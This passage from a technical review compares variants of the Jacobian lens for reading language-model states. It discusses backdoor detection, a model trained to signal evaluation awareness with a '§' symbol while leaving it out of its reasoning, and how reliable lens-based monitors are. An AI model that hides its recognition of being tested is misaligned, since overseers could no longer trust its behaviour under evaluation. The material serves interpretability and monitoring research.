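Ni and Zou also checked what a low score means by having a coordinator order each model to state the wrong answer, whatever it believed. When the models answered alone, they scored 0.48 to 0.79, with Qwen3.5-4B at 0.73. Under the order, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to at most 0.04 for the others. The order gave a model no reason to change its belief, so a score near zero isn't evidence that the belief changed. An earlier design, which decoded the letter of a multiple-choice answer, failed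 the same kind of check. The model's own letter ranked first in none of 1,000 cases, and they stopped relying on that measure.

A high score doesn't prove that the model uses the entity, either. Adding the original entity's direction to the state restored the original answer in 41% of cases on Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for a control entity. On Gemma, where the entity was about as readable as in Qwen3.6-27B, the same intervention had no more effect than the control.

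### Variants of the Jacobian lens

Several groups have changed how the lens computes or averages its derivatives. Each measures improvement with its own test, so the variants are hard to compare.

#### The R-lens

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank et al., 2026) modifies the derivative to reduce the errors that build up as it passes back through many layers. An ordinary derivative can mislead, for example, at normalisation. Doubling a state leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the derivative in the direction of the state is zero, even though the next layer depends on that state. The R-lens treats the divisor in the normalisation as a constant, which makes this derivative nonzero, and it makes related changes in the feed-forward layers.

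*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides an R-lens and an ordinary Jacobian lens for each of eight models. Both lenses were fitted on the same 25 prompts with identical forward computations, so any difference between them comes from the derivative rules. For two of the models, the developers searched over several versions of the R-lens and published the one that performed best, so a comparison on those models may overstate the R-lens's advantage.

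*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that the R-lens changes which directions stand out but adds no new hidden state or vocabulary. The altered matrix no longer gives the exact effect of a small change, so a cleaner list of words needs its own causal test.

#### Energy-filtered Jacobians

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, kept only the pairs of positions with the strongest influence on each other. They defined the energy of a pair as

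$$E_\ell(t,t')=\left\|\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right\|^2$$

and found that a small share of pairs held most of the total. On their account, averaging over the rest mostly adds noise.

The lenses for Qwen3-8B were fitted on 200 examples and tested on the same six kinds of task that Gurnee and colleagues used. One score counts how many consecutive layers, going back from the last, rank the true next token first. The other counts the layer and position pairs where the intermediate concept is among the top ten tokens.

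| Position pairs kept | Layers predicting the next token | Places showing the concept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Top 50% by energy | 0.98 | 18.60 |
| Top 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping the top 20% raised the concept score by 18% overall. The score rose from 40.1 to 48.4 on multilingual prompts but fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4, on multi-step facts. The count has no control word for comparison, and a lens scores for showing a concept even at positions where the prompt hasn't yet given enough information to infer it. Yan and colleagues also compared the cut-offs on the same prompts they used to report the improvement.

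Their theory bears on the objection that the tuned lens is correlational. Let $f(h)$ be the average final state at the current and later positions. If the states $h$ follow a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb E[J_f(h)]=\text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The left side is the averaged derivative, and the right side is the matrix that least squares would learn. So for Gaussian states, the causal and correlational approaches would give the same lens if both had this target. The two differed in the "spider" example because a concept that is either present or absent is far from Gaussian.

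However, the derivation treats $f$ as a function of one state. In a transformer, later outputs also depend on the states at other positions. A regression includes the effect of those other states whenever they are correlated with $h$, while the derivative holds them fixed. The two matrices can therefore differ even when the states are Gaussian.

#### Clustered and time-selective lenses

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's states into eight clusters and averages the derivative within each cluster, which gives eight matrices rather than a single one for every kind of state. It then combines them with separate weights. The aim is to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off in a fine-tuned model. Detecting them would show that the lens is useful for this task, but not that its individual readings are accurate.

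*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines the effect of averaging over later positions. Suppose one direction's effect on four later positions is 1, −1, 1 and −1, while another's is a steady 0.5. The first averages to zero and the second to 0.5, so the lens favours persistent effects. Changing the weights in the average would give lenses that favour other patterns over time. On held-out text, the lens's directions had more consistent effects across positions and contexts than random directions in every model tested. This confirms that the average behaves as its formula implies, but it doesn't test whether the decoded words are right.

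### How much the word list matters

Investigators often want to know whether a model is considering a broad topic, such as whether someone is testing it. They then add up the probabilities that the lens gives to a list of related words, so the total depends on which words they choose. Suppose the lens gives "test" a probability of 0.02 on ordinary programming questions, but gives "evaluation" only 0.0005 when the model recognises an exam. If the list includes both words, the total will mostly detect programming questions.

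Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) could measure the effect of this choice in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* because they had a label for each prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol "§" to its answer when it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They fitted the Jacobian lens on the original model, applied it just before the reasoning began, and averaged the scores over layers chosen without using the labels. The table gives the AUC (called AUROC in the earlier probe tests; 0.5 is chance) for telling prompts whose answers contain the symbol from those whose answers don't.

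| Prompts | Anthropic's word list | Extended word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The lens seems barely able to detect recognition of a test when scored with the first list, but often able to when scored with the second. Vocabulary may not explain the whole difference, because the extended score also subtracts the probability of words about real-world deployment. The higher figure is probably too high, since it was the best of 22 scores and came from the best of 11 positions. On the reasoning problems, a rule based only on whether the prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" reaches an AUC of 0.973, well above either score.

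Donnelly and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tried, including linear probes, was reliable. But a low score at this position doesn't necessarily mean the lens failed, because the model may not recognise the evaluation until later, while it is reasoning.

Taking the words from an outside source leaves less room to tune the list to the labels. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) took words for doubt and certainty from published lists and subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt directions. They tested whether the result predicts wrong answers, controlling for length because wrong answers tend to be longer. Their score beat established methods across three reasoning models and four benchmarks. But it multiplies the lens's measure by the average entropy of the model's predictions, so the overall result doesn't show how much the lens contributes. Pushing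 the states along the doubt directions made the models hesitate on simple questions, which is separate evidence that the directions affect behaviour.

A monitor that uses a lens has to catch problems without raising too many false alarms, and a median AUC doesn't show whether it can. If scores for the two kinds of prompt followed normal distributions with equal spread, a monitor with an AUC of 0.717 would catch about 32% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and about 6% at 1%. Before relying on such a monitor, a developer would need to choose the word list, layers and alarm threshold on one set of cases and measure the detection rate on another.
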